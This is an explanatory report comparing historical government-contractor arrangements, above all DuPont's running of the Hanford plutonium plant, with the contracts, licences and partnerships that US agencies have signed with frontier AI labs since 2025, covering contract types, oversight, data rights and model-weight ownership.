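# Historical government-contractor models as precedents for private AI labs doing national work

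## What is a government-contractor model, and why compare it with AI?

A government-contractor model is a standing arrangement in which an outside organization does work that a government considers vital. The United States relies heavily on such arrangements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026), federal agencies spent over $750 billion on procurement contracts in fiscal year 2024. The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, accounted for about 60% of that. Most of the money buys ordinary goods and services, but contractors have also run the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and built the long-range bombers that carry them.

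Since 2025 the Pentagon's suppliers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and other frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. These labs had already developed their products, mostly with private money, before they became suppliers. In most of the older cases the government decided what it wanted before anyone built it, so the precedents fit AI unevenly.

### Five ways to get something built

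The simplest arrangement is for the government to do the work itself, with its own employees in its own buildings. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, but the government both owns and operates only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, as its then director Brian Anderson wrote in *Director's Corner*.

The other 16 are government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO), meaning that the state owns the plant and a private body runs it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* traces the idea to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build an atomic bomb, when the government asked the University of California to operate what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university supplied the employees and managers. According to the DOE Office of Science's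 *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, officials still set the research objectives and the controls on security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. The government can also change operators and keep the laboratory, as it has with Sandia, which passed from a subsidiary of Western Electric to Lockheed Martin and then to Honeywell.

Many of these laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a label that describes their relationship with the sponsoring agency, not who owns the buildings. A contractor runs an FFRDC for a federal agency, usually for many years. The center is allowed access to sensitive government data and other companies' proprietary data, and in exchange it may not use that access to compete with industry for federal research contracts. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*,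 counts 41 FFRDCs, which together performed over $31 billion of federally supported research in fiscal year 2024.

A government can instead order a product. If the Air Force wants a bomber that nobody sells, it specifies what the aircraft must do and pays a company to design and build it. The prime contractor is the company that holds the main contract and manages the subcontractors.

The government can also buy what the market already sells. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, writes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that the vendor's standard terms, including any acceptable-use policy, are then the starting point. An agency that wants broader rights than other customers get must ask for them and often pay extra.

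Finally, the work can stay in private hands under public regulation. In a regulated monopoly, one company has a market largely to itself, and officials approve its prices and limit its profits. The government need not be a customer. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system this way for much of the twentieth century, and its research arm, Bell Labs, developed within that system. The government could also use antitrust law to constrain such a company through a consent decree, a court-approved settlement that binds a company without a full trial.

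Actual arrangements mix these forms. Sandia's first operator was a subsidiary of Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, so part of a regulated telephone monopoly managed a state-owned weapons laboratory for decades.

### Who pays when the estimate is wrong

Contract types differ mainly in who bears the risk of unexpected costs. Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the contractor bears it. In the Congressional Research Service's example, an agency agrees to pay $100 million for software. If the work costs the company $90 million, it keeps $10 million. If the work costs more than $100 million, the company takes the loss.

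Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee that the two sides set in advance, so the government bears the risk of unexpected costs. Suppose they estimate a missile detection system at $10 million and agree on a fee of $2 million. If allowable costs come to $13 million, the government pays $15 million. If they come to $8 million, it pays $10 million. The contractor's fee is $2 million either way. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.306 Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* describes this type as suitable for research where the effort required is unknown, but also as giving the contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs."

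Between the two sit incentive contracts, which split the surprise by formula. In a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract:

fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

With a target cost of $200 million, a target fee of $16 million and a 50% share, a contractor that finishes at $190 million earns a fee of $21 million, and one that finishes at $210 million earns $11 million. Real contracts usually limit how far the fee can move.

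Fixed-price contracts can go badly when the work has never been done before, because the contractor is promising a price for something it does not yet know how to make. Boeing has reported losses on fixed-price defense programs, including the T-7A trainer and the KC-46A tanker, and the Congressional Research Service cites commentators who expect contractors to be more selective about fixed-price work in future.

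The type of contract also affects how much the government can see of a company's costs. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays allowable costs, so officials have to examine the company's books to judge whether each cost was reasonable and properly charged to the job. They have much less reason to do this under a firm-fixed-price contract. Federal rules prohibit cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial goods and services, so an agency that buys an AI model as a commercial product gives up this means of seeing the company's books.

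Agencies can also use other transaction agreements, which fall outside most ordinary procurement rules and are often used for prototypes. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose auditors work for Congress, describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper." Congress first gave the Pentagon's advanced research agency the power to use these agreements in 1989. The Defense Department committed $1.8 billion under them in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024. They can attract companies that would otherwise avoid defense work because of slow awards, special accounting systems or demands for their intellectual property. GAO also warns that they can reduce accountability and transparency. For ten of the 18 weapon systems it examined, the plan was to move to standard contracts for production, and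 officials told the auditors that standard contracts can give them a better view of costs.

### The forecast that made the comparison popular

Much of the current interest in these precedents goes back to *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner self-published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence.

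Aschenbrenner argued roughly that AI much smarter than people would decide military contests, so Washington would come to treat it as a weapon. He thought a startup could not keep such a system from Chinese intelligence, and that no chief executive should command it. Competing companies would also be tempted to rush past safety problems. Once officials saw this, they would step in, late and clumsily, much as they did with the atomic bomb and Covid. Aschenbrenner said he was describing what would happen, but in the chapter he also plainly argues for government intervention as the only sane option.

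Aschenbrenner thought nationalization was possible but not necessary. He expected something smoother, and suggested that the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Cloud companies, labs and the government might form a joint venture, with the labs agreeing more or less voluntarily to merge. He also used Boeing as a model for what would come afterward. The company built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 with the military, then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Today it can sell civilian jets freely but can sell stealth fighters only to the government.

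This was a forecast made in mid-2024, and its dates have not yet passed. The comparison is loose because the chapter treats the Manhattan Project and Boeing as versions of one thing. The state owned the bomb project's main plants and everything they produced, whereas Boeing is a shareholder-owned company that sells to airlines. Aschenbrenner acknowledges part of this difficulty in a footnote. Private companies make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one, so an AI project on the Boeing pattern would be "unprecedentedly privatized, for the WMD reference class" (weapons of mass destruction). He leaves open how the checks and balances would work and complains that hardly anyone had tried to figure this out.

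### Control and accountability

Aschenbrenner writes in another footnote that Congress, and even the Vice President, did not know about the Manhattan Project. A few congressional leaders did get briefings in 1944, but Congress as a whole voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

Control is the power to decide what is built, when work starts or stops, and how the result is used. Accountability is a duty, owed to an identifiable body, to disclose, be inspected and bear consequences. During World War II, the executive branch had nearly complete control of the atomic bomb. It owed Congress an account of the project, but Congress was in no position to demand one. Placing a technology under government command does not by itself make anyone accountable for it. Aschenbrenner drew a similar lesson and proposed that the Senate confirm the key officials of any AI project.

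### Five questions to ask of any model

The same five questions apply to every arrangement, old or new:

- Ownership: who owns the plant, and who owns the result?
- Direction: who decides what is built and how it is used?
- Money: who pays, and who profits?
- Risk: who bears the loss if the work runs over budget, fails or hurts somebody?
- Inspection: who can look inside, and whom must they tell?

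The government and its contractor usually each hold some rights to software. The government's are called data rights, and they determine how far it can use, copy, change or share the technical data and software it has paid for. Without broad data rights, an agency may be unable to take the work to another supplier.

In AI contracts, the dispute over direction has centered on the term "any lawful use," which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the vendor's own policy forbids it. The government can press a company that will not agree, for example by designating it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that can exclude a supplier from federal contracts on security grounds. The Defense Secretary applied this designation to Anthropic in 2026, though Tillipman notes that people associate it more with foreign adversaries.

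The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, instead draws companies into government work. Its first title lets the President require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defense requires it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) noted in August that most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported a new invocation after that date, in late October.

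Contract types deal with cost overruns, but they do not settle who covers the damage from an explosion or a poisoned river, which can cost far more than the contract is worth. Companies therefore ask for an indemnity, a promise by the government to cover the contractor's losses or liabilities. A company with an indemnity can take on work that might otherwise ruin it, but it also has less to fear from its own mistakes.

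A company that inspects work for the government may have conflicting interests. GW Law defines an organizational conflict of interest as one in which a company's other activities or relationships could bias its advice to the government or its work under the contract, or give it an unfair competitive advantage. A firm that sells AI models and also advises an agency on which models are safe to buy would likely have such a conflict.

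### Four precedents

The precedents examined here differ most in ownership and money. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State for the Manhattan Project. Hanford is the clearest case of a large private firm taking on a dangerous new technology at the federal government's request and on its property. Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) come next because they are the government's most deliberate attempt to buy outside expertise while keeping it independent of commercial interests.

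Bell Labs is included because it was a privately owned laboratory, supported by a commercial business, whose work mattered to the whole country. In that respect it resembles a frontier lab more closely than Hanford does. Aschenbrenner's own comparison was to the large weapons companies, which the Pentagon routinely uses to build major weapons. They also show how a customer's choice of suppliers can narrow. In 1993 a Pentagon official warned defense executives at a dinner to expect lasting cuts, and within a couple of decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the number of firms had fallen from dozens to five: Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman.

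## What have the US government and the AI labs agreed since 2025?

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. From March 2025, before Anthropic had signed a large agreement of its own, the Defense Department also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Since then the government and the labs have signed binding contracts, statements of intent and almost-free software licences, and the dollar figures in the announcements measure very different things.

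### The July 2025 prototype agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), the aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a multi-step task with some independence.

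The agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are binding other transaction agreements for prototypes. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase, evidently the entity through which xAI signed. OpenAI had signed a month earlier. Each agreement is for a "fixed amount" and does not reimburse costs.

A ceiling is the most the government can pay under an agreement, but the government does not promise to pay that much. The obligation is the amount it has legally committed. At signing, this was $1,999,998 for each of the four labs, or 1% of the ceiling. In total, the Pentagon had committed just under $8 million, against combined ceilings of $800 million.

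OpenAI's Pentagon agreement now looks less different from the department's other technology contracts than Breaking Defense (2025) suggested when the award became public. The article contrasted it with contracts that have huge advertised totals, spread over many years, of which only a small part is guaranteed. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, shows that by March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its value by one dollar. Total obligations were still about $2 million. OpenAI had by then agreed to put its models on classified networks, but the entry shows no new money for that expansion under this agreement.

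The labs may have earned considerably more from the military than such entries suggest, because the Pentagon also uses their models inside other contractors' software. HigherGov lists a separate one-year agreement between OpenAI and U.S. Cyber Command from October 2025 for "AI platform training", worth $3.5 million and fully obligated. That is more than had been obligated under the $200 million agreement. The total is hard to trace. The journalist Jack Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site.

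If a prototype succeeds, GAO explains, the department may produce the system on a larger scale. The law allows this without a new competition if the original award was made competitively. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists Anthropic's award as competed, and the database entry for OpenAI lists its award as competed too.

### What the labs promised to do

The Intercept, a news organization, sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its September 2026 article, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes contractual duties that go well beyond supplying software.

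Each lab agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decision-making. The Pentagon hoped the collaboration would let the labs refine their models on problems such as cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

The agreements also provide for an exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the labs test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would give the Pentagon access to their best language models, report on how the models performed, predict where the technology was heading, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google also agreed to provide training, including briefings on how adversaries use AI and seminars on responsible use. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined situation.

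Finally, the labs agreed to forecast risks from upcoming models, including their own. According to the contracts, frontier labs know what the next wave of AI will look like and can help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise." Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports the risks of its own products. Khlaaf also considers the labs' forecasts so far poorly supported by evidence and skewed toward risks that suit them. The labs know things about unreleased models that nobody else knows, but they are also advising a customer on how quickly to adopt what they sell.

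The public cannot see everything the Pentagon is buying, because officials blacked out the descriptions of deliverables added in later amendments. A February 27, 2026, amendment to OpenAI's agreement provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. It also has a section headed "System Oversight," but officials redacted all of its text. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents, though the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

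Even some of the readable text is disputed. One version of OpenAI's contract called for models with "minimal refusal rates," meaning they would seldom refuse a military request. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that the final contract has no such clause.

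### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Early reports counted seven because Oracle joined later the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). xAI is not listed separately because it had become part of SpaceX. Anthropic is not on the list because it had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models.

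The eight companies do different jobs. OpenAI, Google and xAI were extending the prototype work they had begun in 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large cloud services, and NVIDIA designs the chips. Reflection, a startup that NVIDIA backs, had not yet publicly released a model.

The Pentagon disclosed only one term, which allows it to put the technology to "lawful operational use." This closely resembles the "any lawful use" language it wanted from Anthropic. It published no dollar values. According to the announcement, the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities," which leaves unclear who pays for the work. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had already used GenAI.mil, the department's official AI platform, within five months.

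In a July letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had given no details of the contracts beyond that one term. She requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. Without the contracts, an outsider cannot tell whether the law is the only limit on use or whether some companies negotiated others.

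### Licences for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, made much simpler deals. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. In September, GSA (2025) announced that each federal agency could buy xAI's model Grok for 42 cents.

These deals give agencies access to a finished product. At such prices the companies bear nearly all the cost, presumably hoping that agencies will come to rely on the models and later pay a normal price.

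### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order told the Energy Department to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. An executive order does not appropriate money, and it cannot require companies to take part.

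The Department of Energy had signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations by December 18, 2025. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, chipmakers, cloud companies and others. Each had either answered a request for information or was already working on relevant projects with the department and its laboratories. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its own memorandum as a framework for sharing information and a path to later agreements that would define any projects. OpenAI mentions no payment in either direction.

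In February 2026 the Department of Energy added a consortium to bring the members together. According to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), it helps members find partners and respond to funding opportunities. It also runs working groups on AI models, data, computing and robotics. TechWerx, an intermediary run by the research institute RTI International, handles the administration.

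By July the consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. That month the Department of Energy (2026) announced that members had committed more than $800 million in support to the government's program. The support consists of computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding, and the department did not say how much of it was cash. A company that values its own credits at list price can pledge far more than the credits cost it to provide, so the $800 million is not comparable with money that Congress appropriates.

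Smaller amounts of public money move the other way. Congress provided $150 million through 2026 for the laboratories to develop AI models with industry, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The laboratories also hold decades of scientific records, and their supercomputers can generate new data by simulating nuclear reactions or the decay of materials. AI developers are running short of good training data, so access to this data could be worth a lot to them even if no money changes hands.

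Some of this cooperation began before the Genesis Mission. OpenAI had installed its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories to share. It had also helped organize an event at which more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and reported back on the answers.

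The Department of Energy signs a formal contract for projects it pays for. *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) is a set of templates from July that serve as the starting point for negotiations. In the version with milestones, the department pays for each piece of work only after accepting it, and the recipient may have to pay part of the cost. After six months, the department decides whether the project should continue.

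Department officials may visit the recipient's sites. The department's inspector general and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may examine records relevant to the project. The recipient must indemnify the government against liabilities arising from the project, except where the government was at fault. These terms apply to unclassified research, and a signed agreement could differ from the template.

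### Stargate

The federal government would own none of Stargate on the terms announced in January 2025, although it looks like a national project. President Trump presented it at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. OpenAI described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI's use, beginning with $100 billion. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Much of the $500 billion still had to be raised.

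Trump offered the project other help, promising to use emergency declarations so that it could get the electricity it needed. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. She soon backed away from the remark, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. Without a guarantee, investors and lenders would bear the loss if demand fell short.

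### Federal land and shared computers

The government has also offered AI companies places to build. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for data centers and the power plants to supply them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All but the Idaho site were originally built to produce material for nuclear weapons. The department planned to make the land available to private developers, who would pay for construction and operation. The developers would get large secure sites, some with power lines already nearby, and the government would keep ownership of the land.

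When the government and companies share computers, it is harder to say who is helping whom, because a company can own or use part of a machine inside a government laboratory. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD, using public and private money, to build two supercomputers at Oak Ridge. A department official told Reuters that the government would host the machines, the companies would provide them and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The department also announced machines at Argonne National Laboratory with NVIDIA and Oracle, the largest of which, Solstice, was to have 100,000 NVIDIA chips.

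### Who owns the models and their weights?

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. These agreements let agencies use the labs' commercial models, but no public document shows that any agreement has given the government ownership of one.

Ownership is less clear for models that a lab adapts for the military. The descriptions of some deliverables are still secret and could include rights in such models. The Pentagon issued guidance on intellectual property in AI programs in August 2025. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) reports tension between the Pentagon and AI developers over these rights in the following months.

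A lab can own a model without holding the only copy or having any technical means of controlling what a customer does with it. Venado can run OpenAI's models only if their weights are on the machine, so a government laboratory holds a copy of models that OpenAI owns. For the Pentagon's classified networks, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only arrangement in which OpenAI runs its own safety software. Anthropic has much less contact with its models once the military has them, and its limits on use existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no back door into a deployed model and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses it.

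Under the Genesis templates, a recipient may keep the patents on its inventions, while the government gets a free licence to use them. The templates offer two options for data. Under the open one, the government may use and publish everything the recipient delivers. Under the proprietary one, the recipient can keep data from the project confidential for a number of years that the department sets, after which the government's rights become unlimited. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, under which a contractor runs that laboratory, contains similar protection for data from joint AI projects.

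The templates define model weights as "AI artifacts," a term that covers any model the partners create, use or improve in the project, but do not fix who owns them. If a company brings its commercial model to a national laboratory and scientists there train it further on government data, the improved weights would contain both the company's expensive earlier work and knowledge that taxpayers paid for. The templates leave the partners to divide the rights in a separate project agreement. The department must receive a copy, but the recipient may first black out business-sensitive passages that the department does not need to check compliance.

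## How did DuPont build and run Hanford for the Manhattan Project?

The government owned the Hanford reactors, the plutonium they made and the inventions that came out of the work. DuPont, its contractor, had refused any share.

Plutonium is an artificial element that can fuel an atomic bomb. In September 1943 the government, DuPont and the University of Chicago agreed on a statement, *1943 Memorandum Construction* (1943), of what they knew about making it. Scientists had produced about four-millionths of a pound by then, and Hanford's target was about a pound a day.

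### Why DuPont did not want the job

DuPont supplied 40% of the Allies' gunpowder in the First World War and made a great deal of money from it. In the 1930s a Senate inquiry investigated the arms trade, and critics called companies like DuPont "merchants of death." Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president in 1942, thought the accusation baseless but expected to hear it again, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He also doubted that anyone could do what the Army wanted and compared the job to perpetual motion.

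General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945 account, explains that by October the work had become too much for Stone & Webster, the firm in charge of construction. Groves thought DuPont was the best company to take over the plutonium plants.

The Army had already begun to involve DuPont gradually. In August and September the company lent chemical engineers to the University of Chicago, the center of plutonium research, without learning what the work was for. On October 3 it agreed to help design a small plant for separating plutonium from uranium, still without knowing how or why the plutonium would be made. Officials explained the purpose only in November, when they asked whether a full-scale plant was feasible.

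DuPont's people spent three days in Chicago and reported grave difficulties but no obviously fatal ones. When the government asked the company to go ahead, DuPont suggested first comparing plutonium with two rival routes to a bomb. The government set up a committee of five to do this, three of them borrowed from DuPont. That would look like a conflict of interest today, though DuPont was trying to avoid the job and so had little reason to oversell it.

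The committee reported in December, and the government asked DuPont again. Groves told the company that the President, the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff all considered the work of the utmost importance. Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont chemical engineer who later became the company's president, recalled that after this assurance, accepting became a matter of patriotic duty. On December 21, 1942, DuPont signed a letter contract, a short agreement that lets work start before the two sides settle the full terms.

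### The terms

The government protected DuPont from a loss by repaying its costs, whatever they turned out to be. DuPont could hardly have quoted a fixed price, since it had to estimate the cost before it had finished designing the plant. The parties agreed that speed, certainty of production and safety mattered more than cost. The government also paid allowances toward DuPont's general overheads, and DuPont had to return whatever it did not spend, which kept it from making a hidden profit.

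DuPont received a fixed fee of one dollar on top of its costs. Carpenter had wanted no fee. Groves attributes the dollar to "purely legal reasons" in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* (2025). He writes that the government paid it soon after Japan's surrender, before the contract expired. Government auditors objected and asked DuPont to return 33 cents, which amused the company's officers.

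The government's *Hanford For Students and Kids* also reports that DuPont ended up with 67 cents, but TIME reported in 1950 that the government had only just paid DuPont's one-dollar fee, because the contract took so long to wind up.

DuPont also gave up all patent rights at Hanford, though not in its other contracts with the Manhattan Project. This was unusual even within the project, according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization in charge of the project. President Roosevelt wanted the government to control atomic energy through patents as far as possible, but many contractors kept a licence to use their inventions in other fields. General Electric at first insisted on owning any invention that was not important to the project. At Hanford, DuPont refused even the responsibility for reporting inventions. The company could then answer any future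 charge of profiteering by pointing out that it had gained neither money nor a head start in a new industry.

Government ownership of the plant served a similar purpose. The government chose the site, bought or leased the land and supplied the uranium. DuPont handed over the plutonium at Hanford, and the government was entirely responsible for it from then on. The company formally stated that it had no opinion on whether plutonium would work as a weapon. DuPont did not own the plutonium and had no say in how the Army used it.

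The indemnity was the most valuable term. According to the 1943 memorandum, if the cooling water stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, water in the reactor's central tubes would start to boil within three seconds. The reactor might then burst and release a cloud of radioactive smoke that would kill or injure people until the wind diluted it. The parties agreed that "no precautions will guarantee safety."

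The government therefore accepted responsibility for the hazards and promised to hold DuPont harmless. The promise covered the results of DuPont's own judgment and its employees' acts or omissions, so the company was protected even if the damage was partly its fault.

Groves explains that ordinary insurance was impossible because insurers would have had to share the secret with many other firms to spread the risk. Even with full knowledge, they could not have estimated how likely an accident was, how much damage it would do or when the injuries would appear. He had in mind the women who painted luminous watch dials with radium around the time of the First World War, many of whom fell ill years later. The government set up a fund for smaller claims and left it under DuPont's control so it would still be available decades later, but officials had to approve each payment. DuPont also wanted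 the President's personal backing, so Roosevelt initialed a letter that set out the arrangement, and the company kept a copy.

The 1943 memorandum was part of this protection. It recorded that DuPont had no experience of nuclear physics, that the company had taken the job only because the government insisted, and that nobody could promise success. If the plant failed or blew up, DuPont could use the memorandum to show that the government had known the risks.

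### Who decided what

The Army decided how much plutonium it wanted and first planned for four reactors. DuPont calculated how soon one, two, three or four reactors could produce each batch of 33 to 40 pounds that the military wanted, and the Army's contracting officer chose three. The Army also picked the site, in a thinly populated part of Washington State with plenty of cold river water and electric power.

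The Chicago scientists worked out the basic process, answered DuPont's questions and studied the health hazards. DuPont needed the university's agreement before acting on any major technical decision. This gave the government a check on DuPont by people who understood the science and did not work for the company.

DuPont engineered the Hanford plant, hired the people who built and operated it, and ran it once it was finished. Greenewalt traveled between Chicago and the company's headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, to translate the physicists' findings into terms engineers could use.

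The choice of coolant shows how the division of labor worked, with Chicago's scientists developing the options and DuPont's engineers choosing between them. The Chicago laboratory first preferred helium, and DuPont accepted this. Meanwhile, a group at Chicago under the physicist Eugene Wigner had worked out a design that used water. After further study, DuPont switched to water because helium might leak, was scarce and needed large blowers that were hard to get quickly.

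Chicago's formal agreement did not make it DuPont's equal. Nuclear News (2018) describes a similar division of work at the pilot plant in Tennessee, where DuPont did the design and the laboratory checked it, and concludes that DuPont was clearly in charge. In *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004), George Bankoff, a veteran of the project, complained that some well-known accounts gave DuPont too little credit by passing over its engineers' part in making the process work.

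Construction of Hanford ran from March 1943 to March 1945, and DuPont hired more than 50,000 workers. Besides the reactors, the company ran Richland, the town for plant employees, under Army supervision. The plant's patrol policed the streets, and DuPont's medical department inspected the food shops. When unions tried to organize the operating staff, the War Department asked them to wait until security allowed it, and they agreed.

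### The spare tubes that saved the B Reactor

The best-known example of DuPont's engineering judgment concerns the B Reactor, the first reactor at Hanford. It was a block of graphite 36 feet high and 36 feet wide, with aluminum tubes running through it. Workers loaded the tubes with short cylinders of uranium, and river water flowed around the cylinders to cool them.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some of these split more atoms and keep the chain reaction going, while others turn uranium into plutonium. If material in the reactor absorbs too many neutrons without splitting, the reaction dies out.

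The physicists calculated that the reactor needed 1,500 tubes. The parties to the 1943 memorandum knew that the by-products of splitting uranium might absorb neutrons and "poison" the reactor, but not how badly. John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, urged the company to leave more room for error, and the engineer George Graves began arguing for this too. Graves and a colleague told DuPont's manufacturing director that the reactor would probably fall short of its planned 250 megawatts of heat.

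They proposed larger fuel assemblies and 2,004 tubes, an increase of about a third. In an account published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the colleague recalled that there was little time left, because the shielding blocks needed a hole for every tube and were about to leave for Hanford. Some scientists complained that DuPont was being too cautious, but the company made the change.

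The B Reactor started up in September 1944 with uranium in only 901 of its tubes. After several days of rising power, the reaction faded and then stopped. Some hours later the reactor could run again, but the reaction faded once more. Operators first looked for a water leak, but the timing led the physicists to a better explanation.

Splitting uranium produces a form of iodine that decays into xenon-135. According to the Manhattan District (1946), xenon-135 absorbs neutrons about 70 times as readily as any element then known. As it built up, it stopped the reaction. No new iodine formed while the reactor was stopped, and the xenon decayed with a half-life of a little over nine hours. Once enough had decayed, the reaction could start again.

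With 901 tubes loaded, the reactor could run continuously at only about 3 megawatts. The physicists predicted that 1,500 tubes would give less than 100 megawatts, under half of what the Army needed. They expected all 2,004 tubes to give 216 megawatts at first and more later, as impurities burned away and plutonium built up. DuPont loaded the extra tubes, and workers removed the first irradiated uranium on Christmas Day. The second Hanford reactor reached its full 250 megawatts in 1945.

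More uranium also made the reactor harder to control when it contained no xenon, especially at first start-up and after a long shutdown. DuPont had allowed for this too, by including nine control rods when the calculations called for about three.

Luck played a part, since nobody had predicted xenon's exact effect. The contract also helped, because it reimbursed DuPont's costs and the extra 504 tubes therefore cost the company nothing. Under a fixed-price contract, DuPont would have paid for them itself.

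### What Congress knew

Some members of Congress tried to find out what they were paying for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating waste in war production, began asking about the Hanford plant near Pasco, Washington. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned him and asked him to stop.

The War Department was still fending off such questions in February 1945, when the whole bomb project had cost $1.2 billion. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes how Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, took the money from the budget of the Army's Corps of Engineers and from a general fund for speeding up war production. Officials mentioned the project to the House appropriations subcommittees in closed sessions, sometimes off the record, but told them little about it.

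Albert Engel, a Republican congressman on one of those subcommittees, had spent a year pressing for a visit. He told Patterson that he had a duty to find out what the money was for and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He cited the reputations of the scientists and the industrial companies in charge, so DuPont's reputation became part of the case against asking questions.

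Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being." He also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen to tour the main sites. Members of Congress could therefore get a little information by threatening to make trouble, but they had no way to judge whether the work was safe or worthwhile.

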